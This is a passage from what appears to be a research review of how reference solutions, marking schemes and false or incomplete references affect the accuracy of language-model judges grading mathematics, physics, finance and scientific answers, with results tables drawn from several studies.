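All six ProofBench judges date from 2025 or earlier. If blind judges go wrong because they can't solve the problems, the benefit of a reference solution should shrink as models get better at olympiad mathematics. Better models should still benefit just as much from knowing the experts' conventions for partial credit, because they can't work out from the mathematics whether a particular examiner gives 2 points or 3 for a lemma. Each later study repeats part of the experiment, and none tests all four conditions on a current frontier model.

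The newer judges seem better calibrated. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the same proofs with the same schemes. The older model gave 0.34 points more on average. It gave partial credit to work that the newer model marked 0 and withheld full marks from some of the best work. Human grades agreed better with the newer model. The older model's marks drifted towards the middle of the scale even when it had a scheme, so the lack of a scheme cannot be the only cause of that drift.

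In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, having both the reference solution and the marking scheme still helped more recent judges on average, although some small models did worse with them. Other recent studies mostly have judges label a proof correct or incorrect. Naik and colleagues tested judges without a reference solution on three sets of proofs, including ProofBench. Averaged over three prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, and the weakest of four smaller open models reached 76.6%. The wording of the prompt could affect accuracy more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, because the judge began to reject correct proofs. Combining the verdicts of 12 calls with varied prompts raised the weakest model's accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%.

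Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, supplied the reference solution but withheld the marking schemes. On 200 olympiad proofs, two cheap open models agreed with the human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On ProofBench, three cheap models reached Cohen's kappas between 0.61 and 0.73. Grayzel contrasts this with the blind judges of Naik and colleagues, where small models trailed by about 10%, and suggests that a weak judge has less to work out for itself when given the reference solution. This fits the ProofBench account, but the two studies used different models, prompts and pass marks, and Grayzel did not run the judges blind. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reference.

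In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) ran the same judge with and without a marking scheme and found that the scheme did little to improve its verdicts on proofs. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, passed almost every correct proof either way. Of the proofs it passed, 22.9% were correct without a scheme and 24.5% with one. A stricter prompt, still without a scheme, raised this to 57.6%. On problems with a final answer, the scheme raised the share of passed solutions that had the right answer from 60.4% to 92.3%, probably because it contained the answer and the judge only had to compare.

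This conflicts with ProofBench less than it first seems to. Much of the error that a scheme removed there was in partial credit, and a judge that gives 3 points to a proof worth 1 has still correctly failed it. The scheme also had more effect on a better judge. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained the same model on human verdicts without schemes, giving it a scheme raised the share of correct proofs among those it passed from 54.0% to 59.7%. A version trained with schemes reached only 39.7%.

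## Tests against answers whose correctness is already known

In ProofBench, the experts graded from the same marking schemes as the judges, and some of the judges' apparent errors may have been the experts' mistakes. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking questions with a single checkable answer and settling that answer before marking starts. A program can then label each response correct or incorrect, so nobody has to decide how much partial credit to give. Most proofs can't be tested this way because they don't have a single checkable answer.

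### Early tests of reference-guided judging

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced giving a judge model a reference solution when it grades mathematics. They had noticed that GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary problem it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. They then tested GPT-4 on 10 mathematics questions, each with one answer from LLaMA-13B and one from Vicuna-13B, shown in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to reason first reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3.

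Ten questions are too few to establish a real difference between 6 failures and 3, though the drop from 14 is large. GPT-4 wrote the reference by solving the problem before it saw the two answers, and the reference was not a verified key. The test therefore mainly shows the benefit of solving a problem independently before marking it.

*LiveBench* (2024) considers the harder case in which the judge may be unable to solve the questions itself. It reports that GPT-4 Turbo's error rates were too high for practical use when it graded competition mathematics and logic puzzles without the answers. It adds that a judge with the true answer will "of course" be able to tell whether a response is correct.

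Language-model judges have made mistakes even when given the correct answer. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) describes a manual check of 100 verdicts from each of three judges on grade-school word problems. GPT-4o accepted no wrong answers but rejected some correct ones, always over units. Gemma-2-27b rejected no correct answers but accepted some wrong ones. An answer key provides the correct value but doesn't specify how closely a response must match it.

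### Answers computed from solar cell records

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, removed human graders from the process almost entirely. They used 755 questions built from templates about perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to absorb light, and computed every answer by querying a database of 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some questions ask for one figure from one paper. Others ask for a maximum, a count of papers, a median, a comparison between two materials or a trend over several years.

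Six systems, all using the open model Qwen3-14B, answered every question, for a total of 4,530 answers. One system answered without consulting any sources, four first retrieved passages from the literature in different ways, and one could also query the database. Under fixed rules, a single figure had to be within 1% of the known answer, a median had to be within 5%, and a count had to be exact. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct.

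Three judges then marked every answer under three conditions: with the key and the tolerance rule, with the material the system had retrieved, and with only the question and answer.

| Judge | Shown | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
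| | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without the key, Claude gave the right verdict on 84.9% of answers. A program that rejected every answer would have been right on 79.6%, only 5.3 percentage points less. When Claude marked 300 answers a second time without the key, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same.

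The retrieved passages didn't help Claude because they contained too little of the evidence. A judge had at most eight passages, totaling about 2,400 words, while a median or a trend could depend on hundreds of papers. On comparisons and trends, Claude's kappa was at least 0.90 with the key and 0.09 or lower, about chance level, without it.

Claude accepted 30.0% of wrong answers with passages and 35.0% without them, even on questions about a single paper, where passages should help more. A paper on solar cells usually reports many devices, including untreated controls and early versions, so an efficiency of 16.5% may appear in the paper but belong to the wrong cell.

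Source material can help a judge when it covers the question. In a test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Retrieved material also improved the two small judges in the solar cell study. Qwen3-14B accepted far fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. Qwen3-8B mostly became stricter and rejected twice as many correct answers as before.

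The kappa of 0.982 overstates how well Claude understands solar cells. With the key, it only had to find the claimed value in a few sentences and compare it with a number, much as the scoring program had done. Without the key, Claude had to guess whether the question allowed a record efficiency from a cell that stacks two light-absorbing layers, or from a test under dim indoor light. It also had no tolerance rule in that condition, so some of its apparent errors may come from applying a different standard. A condition with the tolerance rule but no key would have separated these effects, but Han and colleagues did not include one.

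The results therefore don't carry over directly to mathematics. A good enough model can make its own answer key by solving √(x+6) = x, but it can't work out by reasoning the median of hundreds of measurements it has never seen. A judge that could query the database might do much better, but none of the three conditions allowed this.

Computed keys also depend on the data behind them. Han and colleagues found 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on indoor or dim-light cells. Six of the 755 answers relied on these records, and leaving them out changed kappa by at most 0.005. The questions, keys and verdicts are not public, so other researchers can't look for further errors.

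### Cancelling errors and wrong rankings

With the retrieved material, Claude's grading put overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. But of the 4,530 answers, it rejected roughly 310 of the about 924 correct ones and accepted roughly 320 of the 3,606 wrong ones. The total was close because these errors nearly cancelled out.

Whether the two kinds of error balance out in an average score depends on how many answers are correct. If Claude kept the same two error rates on a set in which 80% of the answers were correct, it would accept 66.8% of the correct answers and 8.9% of the wrong ones, and report an accuracy of about 55% instead of 80%. A matching total on one set therefore does not show that the totals will match on another.

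The rankings of the six systems were more robust, at least with Claude as the judge. The system that could query the database was right 52.6% of the time, the four that retrieved only text between 13.6% and 19.6%, and the one working from memory 4.2%. Claude ranked all six correctly with the key (Kendall's τ of 1.00). The correlation fell to 0.87 with the retrieved material and 0.73 with neither. If there were no ties, Claude misordered one of the 15 pairs in the first case and two in the second. The ranking was easy to get mostly right because the best and worst systems were well separated from the other four.

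Without the key, both small judges ranked the system working from memory first, although it was by far the worst. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. A team that relied on either judge would have concluded that looking up the literature made answers worse.

Han and colleagues attribute this to judging by plausibility, since a made-up efficiency figure can sound as reasonable as a measured one. Another possible reason is that Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers. The memory-only system's answers reflect what the model learned in training, and a judge from the same family may have learned the same things. Testing small judges from another developer would help distinguish the two explanations.

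### Wrong answers from database queries

Claude overestimated the best system the most. Without the key, it accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%, when it was 52.6%. For the systems that only retrieved text, Claude accepted between 6% and 11% of wrong answers. An answer based on a query has an exact figure from the data, even when the query retrieved the wrong thing.

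Showing Claude the queries and up to 50 rows of their results cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 26.0%. It could now find mistakes in the method, such as computing a mean where the question asked for a median, or using a loose filter that mixed lead-free tin cells with cells made from both tin and lead. But it also rejected more correct answers. The reported accuracies imply that it rejected about 16% of them without the queries and results, and Han and colleagues report 24.2% with them.

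This system gave about 358 wrong answers. Claude accepted about 167 of them with no help, 93 with the query logs and 3 (0.8%) with the key.

### Whether a judge can mark what it cannot answer

No judge could answer the solar cell questions without the data. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used questions that a model might be able to answer, so they could compare its marking on questions it answered correctly with its marking on those it answered incorrectly. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. One asks how a two-year telephone lease, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, appears in accounts that cover its first nine months. The solution spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for nine months. Subtracting the $3,000 already paid leaves an accrued expense of $4,875. The team also corrected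 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark.

Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. The labels came from people, so this design is less clean than the solar cell study, but the annotators had verified solutions and strict instructions to fail a response if any part was wrong. Three people labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which they reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. These are their kappas with the human labels when they marked one response at a time:

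| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: human reference | Could not: no reference | Could not: own answer | Could not: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
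| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions it could not answer, every judge graded poorly without a reference and much better with a human reference. GPT-4o gained 0.65 on those questions but only 0.13 on questions it had answered correctly. If the questions it could not answer were hard to grade for some other reason, such as long or obscure responses, we would not expect a reference to help so much more with them. This is better evidence than ProofBench offers that judges without a reference fail because they don't know the answer.

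Surprisingly, GPT-4o with a human reference agreed with people better on the questions it had failed (kappa 0.81) than on those it could answer (0.59). But kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, which probably differs between the two groups of questions. Comparisons between the groups are therefore less reliable than comparisons between references within the same group.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt how strongly a model's ability to judge answers is linked to its ability to answer the questions itself. The study tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and found that most were biased towards calling answers correct. On a broad multiple-choice test, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge with this bias scores well on easy questions, where most answers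 are right, and poorly on hard ones, even if its own ability to answer makes no difference.

To allow for this, they recorded whether the judge could answer the question (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the response was correct (A). They then computed the correlation between G and J with A held fixed:

r(G,J|A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

The result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. So knowing the answer helps a judge less reliably than the raw averages suggest, and a model's score on an exam is a poor predictor of how well it will mark that exam without help. The finding of Krumdick and colleagues still holds, because they changed the reference while keeping the judge, questions and responses the same.

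The more recent *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) also found that judges tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference, across three languages. The study first checked what the judges knew about a task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85% of verdicts in the most extreme case, and a comparison with a sample of human labels showed that the changes were generally improvements. Kranti and Vajjala recommend marking a sample with references before trusting a judge to work without them.

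Claude's marks in the solar cell study were too generous only in total. It rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones, but there were so many wrong answers that it still overestimated accuracy. Whether a blind judge inflates the total therefore depends on the share of answers that are wrong as well as on the judge's error rates.

A reference can also make up for a judge's smaller size. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references could mark better than GPT-4o without them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar effect with newer models, on pairs of responses with known correct answers. With a reference, 11 of 14 models designed for quick decisions chose the correct response in 90.3% to 93.4% of cases, too close to a Claude Opus judge's result for the test to distinguish them. This supports Grayzel's suggestion that a cheap judge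 with a reference solution can replace an expensive one, at least where only one answer is right.

### Model-written references and circularity

Good references take a lot of work. Each finance question and its solution took about an hour to write and check. It takes less work to have the judge solve the problem first and use its own answer as the reference, as Zheng and colleagues did.

Lin and colleagues systematically tested having models judge answers by comparing them with their own. On the multiple-choice test, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and they expect the threshold to vary between datasets. The method also raised the correlation between how well models answer and how well they judge by about 0.35 on average. They present this as a benefit because developers can then choose a judge by its test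 score. But the higher correlation doesn't show that the marks have improved. It would rise for almost any judge that compares answers with its own, because its verdicts then depend on whether its own answers are right.

In a simple model, the judge's own answer is right with probability g, whatever the student wrote, and the judge passes only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer to a problem it got wrong itself, so its false rejection rate is 1 − g. It accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If s is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, the false acceptance rate is (1 − g)s. With g = 0.8 and s = 0.3, the judge rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 6% of wrong ones. A judge that was too generous when it had no answer to compare against may therefore become too harsh.

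In practice, s may be high when one model marks another, because models learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes. It should be highest when a model marks itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly passed their own answers more often than those of other models, and that the gap was particularly large when the judges had no reference or one they had written themselves. In a test where judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response, giving GPT-4o its own answers as references raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest, where it needed more help.

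The judge's own answer also doesn't show which of these two cases applies. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and many people used them as the standard key. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 references and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

A person doesn't have to write the reference, but someone does have to check it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the researchers compared five kinds of reference across all the judges:

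| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Verified answers from GPT-4o did about as well as human ones, given margins of error of 0.06 to 0.08. The unrelated reference made little difference, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reference's content and not from having an example of a good answer. Judges did worse with a slightly wrong reference than with none, mainly because they marked correct responses wrong when they disagreed with the reference.

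Even so, the judges did not always follow the wrong reference. If they had, they would have rejected every correct response, and kappa would have been about 0 or lower. Most of their departures were mistakes, such as claiming that a response agreed with the reference when it did not, though a judge sometimes identified the reference's error and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) likewise reports unreliable scores when a false reference conflicts with what the judge believes.

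### Right answers with bad reasoning

A key of this kind doesn't cover the working. A program and a judge with the key would both pass Ana despite her flawed reasoning, and the study would record perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues explicitly tell the judge in their prompt to consider only the final answer. A high kappa on such a test therefore doesn't contradict the Durham physics study, where a key did not noticeably help judges find flawed reasoning of this kind.

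The same gap may distort the solar cell results. A query that computes a mean instead of a median is wrong, but the scoring rule counts its answer as correct if the two values are within 5% of each other. A judge that rejects the answer because of the mistake in the query is then counted as making a false rejection. Some of the 24.2% of correct answers that Claude rejected with the query logs might be such cases. Han and colleagues don't report how many, and finding out would require reading the queries.

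Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to fail a response if any part of it was wrong, which comes closer to grading the reasoning. But this rule also lets graders disagree, which a computed key avoids. Even with a full solution to consult, all three annotators agreed on a definite verdict for only 54% of the responses.

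## What judges do when the reference is wrong or is one of several right answers

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges did worse with a slightly wrong reference than with none. Wrong references are common enough for this to matter. Researchers found errors in 16 of 99 official physics answers in one check and in 15 of 40 model-written references in another. A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it gives only one of several acceptable answers, because the judge may fail a student who gave another.

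### The Durham test with false solutions

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues used 1,151 physics questions to measure the effect of a wrong reference. Of these, 350 came from GCSE papers (which English pupils usually sit at 16), 370 from A-level papers and 431 from university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three human markers graded them while able to see the official answer. The majority mark was the expert grade, and 652 answers earned full marks.

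Five judges then marked every answer three times: blind, with the official solution, and with a false solution. To make the false solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed each official one in one of five mechanical ways:

- introducing a factor-of-10 error
- flipping a sign
- replacing a zero with another number
- swapping the multiple-choice option
- doubling the main number

The false version had to differ clearly from the right answer but keep the same formatting. These changes mostly affect a final value, so the test shows more about wrong answer keys than about a faulty step in a long derivation.

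In the table, error is the mean absolute error as a fraction of the marks available, and the committee's mark is the average of the five judges' marks.

| Judge | Error: blind | Error: official | Error: false | Rank correlation: blind | Rank correlation: official | Rank correlation: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
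| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

For comparison, the human markers' average distance from the majority mark was 0.051. The comparison slightly favors them, because each marker's vote helped decide the majority.

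False solutions hurt grading much more than official ones helped it. For the committee, the official solution lowered error by 0.044, while the false one raised it by 0.189. If a share q of the references were false, the committee's expected error would be 0.083 + 0.233q, which equals the blind error of 0.127 when q is about 19%. The threshold is about 30% for Claude but only 4% for Grok, whose error fell little with official solutions and rose most with false ones. A rate of 16 wrong answers in 99 would be just below the committee's threshold, and 15 in 40 would be well above it. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because real mistakes may be less damaging than the deliberate ones tested here.

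Some of the improvement over blind marking when judges had official solutions could come from stricter instructions. Blind judges were told to assess scientific correctness, while judges with a solution were told to mark by comparing the answer with it and to "be strict about what earns credit". The prompt was the same for official and false solutions, so differences in wording don't affect that comparison. But because the prompt told judges to compare, the result doesn't show what they would do if warned that the solution might be wrong.

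### Which answers the official solution helped

On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without the official solution and 0.084 with it. Together with the overall figures, this implies that its error on the other 499 answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08, so the whole gain came from flawed answers. Stricter wording alone would probably have raised the error on correct answers by more than 0.005, which suggests that the solution itself produced most of the improvement.

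Yeadon and colleagues also looked at answers on which all five judges contradicted the human grade. When the judges graded without the official solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given zero. That number fell to 2 when they had the solution. The researchers attribute the errors made without it to answers that looked plausible, with sensible units and scientific notation.

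Their two printed examples suggest another reason. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The official answer, 2.8 × 10⁷ N, includes the pressure of the atmosphere, while GPT-3.5's answer, 4.2 × 10⁶ N, is the force from the water alone. The other asks how much water a man must evaporate to lose half the energy from 3,000 kcal of food. The official answer, 2.59 kg, fits the energy needed to evaporate water near body temperature, while GPT-3.5's answer, 2.76 kg, fits the energy needed near boiling point. In both cases, a judge that hadn't seen the official answer may have checked the arithmetic correctly without knowing which assumption the examiner wanted, which the official answer would have shown.

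Unanimous zeros for fully correct answers instead rose, from 9 when the judges graded blind to 12 when they had the official solution. The difference is too small to mean much, but the solution clearly didn't help with these cases. Some of the answers were estimates, such as the number of books that fit in a library, for which many values are reasonable. Others differed from the official answer only in rounding or wording. On a question about how much longer 100 metres is than 100 yards, the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the official answer was 9.4.

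### How far the judges deferred to false solutions

The five judges often deferred to false reference solutions, but far from always. They took away between 29% and 60% of the marks on the 652 fully correct answers. A judge that gave all of these answers zero would have had an overall error of at least 0.57, while the highest error among the five was 0.384. But on five multi-mark questions, every judge gave zero to a fully correct answer, even where the answer included a clear derivation.

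Yeadon and colleagues say that false solutions left the ranking intact. That overstates how well the individual judges did, since GPT-5.2's rank correlation fell from 0.863 to 0.640. The committee's ranking was less affected, probably because the same false solutions didn't mislead every judge, so a correct answer often kept some marks in the average. The correlation also pools answers to 1,151 different questions, so it is weak evidence of whether a judge could rank 30 pupils who answered the same question and were all marked against the same false solution.

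Having the judge reason before grading gave mixed results. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was made to work step by step first, its error with false reference solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. A separate DeepSeek model that reasons by default did worse, at 0.391. The researchers suggest that it used its longer reasoning to compare the answer with the reference solution rather than to check the physics.

Repeating the grading did not reveal that a reference solution was false. Over five runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same mark every time to 89.4% of answers when it had no reference solution, 93.4% when it had the official one and 89.5% when it had a false one. Its marks were far less accurate with a false solution than with none.

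Disagreement between different judges was more informative, at least in blind marking. Having a human mark the 20% of answers on which the five judges differed most would remove 59% of the committee's total error and leave an error of 0.065 on the rest. A department without reliable solutions could use disagreement to decide which scripts to check. Disagreement tracked error less closely on Durham's 771 longer examination questions, where the rank correlation between the two was 0.40, compared with 0.85 on the short ones.

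### Judges that go against the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that judges rely on what they learned in training instead of the reference. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three question-answering datasets and 452 from a fourth, and replaced each reference answer with a false one. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, it replaced the tiger Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what makes up Iceland.

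Thirteen judges then marked two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the false reference. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it followed the reference the judge was given, so a judge with a false reference had to fail the true answer and pass the false one.

GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random swaps. That looks like guessing, but the separate results for the two answers show something else. These are the results for five judges on SciQ with false references:

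| Judge | Random swap: true answer failed | Random swap: false answer passed | Plausible swap: true answer failed | Plausible swap: false answer passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 93.7% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 32.1% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 40.8% | 97.3% |

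A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in every column, and GPT-5 comes close. With random swaps, GPT-4o marked most answers wrong, both the true ones and those that matched the swapped reference. It behaved roughly as if an answer had to match both the reference and the model's own answer. Qwen-2.5-72B departed from the reference more clearly, passing about three quarters of the true answers even though they contradicted it.

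### Why one study finds deference and the other resistance

Much of the conflict disappears when the same kind of answer is compared. The Durham result is mainly about correct answers marked against a false solution. GPT-4o failed 94% of such answers when the reference was swapped for a plausible false one, which the Durham researchers would call strong deference. Most of GPT-4o's apparent resistance to false references comes from how it marked false answers that match them. Those answers would have been rare at Durham because GPT-3.5 didn't write its answers to fit the false solutions. The scoring also differs, so a judge that passes a correct answer despite a false reference is right by the Durham standard and wrong by the other.

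The strength of the judge's own belief explains some of the rest. In the swapped-reference study, judges lost almost no accuracy when the replacement was the answer they had given themselves. They also lost less on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. A model can remember that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a particular pool, and the Durham prompt asked for a mark with no working. The need to calculate would also explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 was misled less by false solutions when it worked through the problem first.

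GPT-4o also lost more accuracy when the reference was swapped for a random answer than for a plausible one. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, it lost 37.3 percentage points with random swaps and 13.0 with plausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning widened this difference on SciQ, raising the loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps and lowering it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. An absurd reference seems to make the judge rely on its own knowledge instead. A physics solution that is wrong by a factor of two looks much more like a plausible swap.

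Telling GPT-4o to use only the supplied reference and not its own knowledge had a moderate effect, reducing its loss on Natural Questions with random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 points. The standard prompt already labeled the reference the "gold target", so the Durham instruction to mark by comparison probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies.

Judges also differ in how closely they follow a false reference. GPT-5, the newest model in the swapped-reference study, followed false references almost perfectly. Its successor, GPT-5.2, had one of the largest errors when given false solutions in the Durham study, where Claude and Gemini were less affected. These results fit a trend of newer GPT models following the reference more closely, though the two studies used different questions and prompts.

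Whether a judge should follow a reference it disagrees with depends on the reason for the conflict. It should follow an examiner's unusual convention, but not a misplaced decimal point. Neither study asked the judge to report a suspected mistake in the reference. The swapped-reference researchers did read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model openly relied on its own knowledge. Anyone who read that reasoning would know to check the reference, which they could not tell from the mark alone.

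### Correct references that leave answers out

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests a different case, where the reference is right but other answers are too. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 632 sentences from summaries of news articles for factual errors. When it saw only the summary, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences as wrong. With the article added, it flagged 31%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769.

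The researchers then added a correct summary written by a person. The judge still had the article, but it now flagged 70% of the correct sentences, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.618. Two repeat runs gave almost the same figure. With the human summary but not the article, balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than with neither.

Two good summaries of one article can select different facts. The researchers believe that the judge treated a fact missing from the human summary as unsupported, although the article contained it. They suggest that the judge did this because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. They didn't test this explanation, and the result comes from one judge and one dataset.

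On questions with a single right answer, the same judge did better with a reference answer. Adding one to the source material raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. The problem is therefore limited to tasks where the reference is one of many acceptable answers.

Leaving out the reference may not solve the problem, because a judge can still expect one particular answer. When the prompt included the question but no source material, this judge flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. The question may have led it to think of one answer and reject others, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

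Even a list of several references can have gaps. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied short factual questions with lists of accepted answers. In 624 development answers, a judge that compared each answer with the list wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed 5, and most of the wrong failures occurred where the list was incomplete. In a later sample, human annotators who checked the facts themselves estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset were true, but that only about 4% of those marked correct were false. A match with a reference is good evidence that an answer is right, much stronger than a mismatch is as evidence that it is wrong.

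### How this penalises alternative solutions in mathematics

In a reference solution to a mathematics problem, the final answer is usually the only right one, so a judge can safely reject anything that is not equivalent to it. The steps before it, however, are only one of several ways to reach that answer. If a judge requires a solution to match the whole reference, it will mark down an alternative such as Cleo's for lacking steps it didn't need.

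This can happen even without any intent to enforce one method. Checking whether a solution contains the expected steps is easier than checking whether an unfamiliar argument works. If judges make the easier check in mathematics, as they seem to with news summaries, they will treat a difference from the reference as a gap in the proof. The study of teaching assistants in proof courses reported lower grades for this reason. A small slip can also lower the grade more on an unusual route, because the reference doesn't help the judge decide how much of the later argument still holds. Ma and colleagues found that even a mislabelled point could make their judge treat long chains of later steps as unproven.

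A reference can reduce a judge's average error even when it makes the judge under-mark valid alternative solutions. Suppose 100 students answer a 4-mark question. Without the reference, the judge gives 20 weak answers one mark too many. With it, the judge marks those answers correctly but gives 1 out of 4 to four students whose alternative solutions deserve full marks. The total error falls from 20 marks to 12, so the average error falls by 0.08 marks per student. To find this problem, researchers need to report the marks for correct alternative solutions separately.

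We can learn little about these students from the Durham study. Most of its questions were too short for the method to vary much, and GPT-3.5 may not use the methods that a real class would. Official solutions improved grading in that study, but they could still worsen the grading of long proofs by a larger amount.

### Ways to credit other routes

The simplest remedy is to permit other methods in the prompt, as the Durham prompt did for methods that are "clearly correct". The strict prompt printed by Qu and colleagues ranks the mathematical validity of the proof above the marking scheme. It calls the reference "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that a solution like the reference is enough for full marks but isn't required. The same prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme when assigning points, and a judge could resolve that conflict either way. *RefGrader*, which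 also groups reference solutions by approach, instructs its judge to treat the scheme as milestones that students can reach by the expected path or another.

Allowing a judge to accept alternative answers doesn't enable it to recognise valid ones. One judge that Feng and colleagues tested had an instruction to accept "true alternative answers" but still withheld an average of 16% of the credit from correct answers. It also had to use only the supplied list as evidence, so it had no good way to confirm an answer that the list omitted.

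Giving the judge several reference solutions helps more directly, provided they cover the methods students use. Olympiad organisers often publish more than one solution, and a teacher can add a new one after finding it in a student's script. The judge can then mark each answer against the closest reference. This would help a student who uses the second most common method, but an answer that uses a new method would still match none of the references well.

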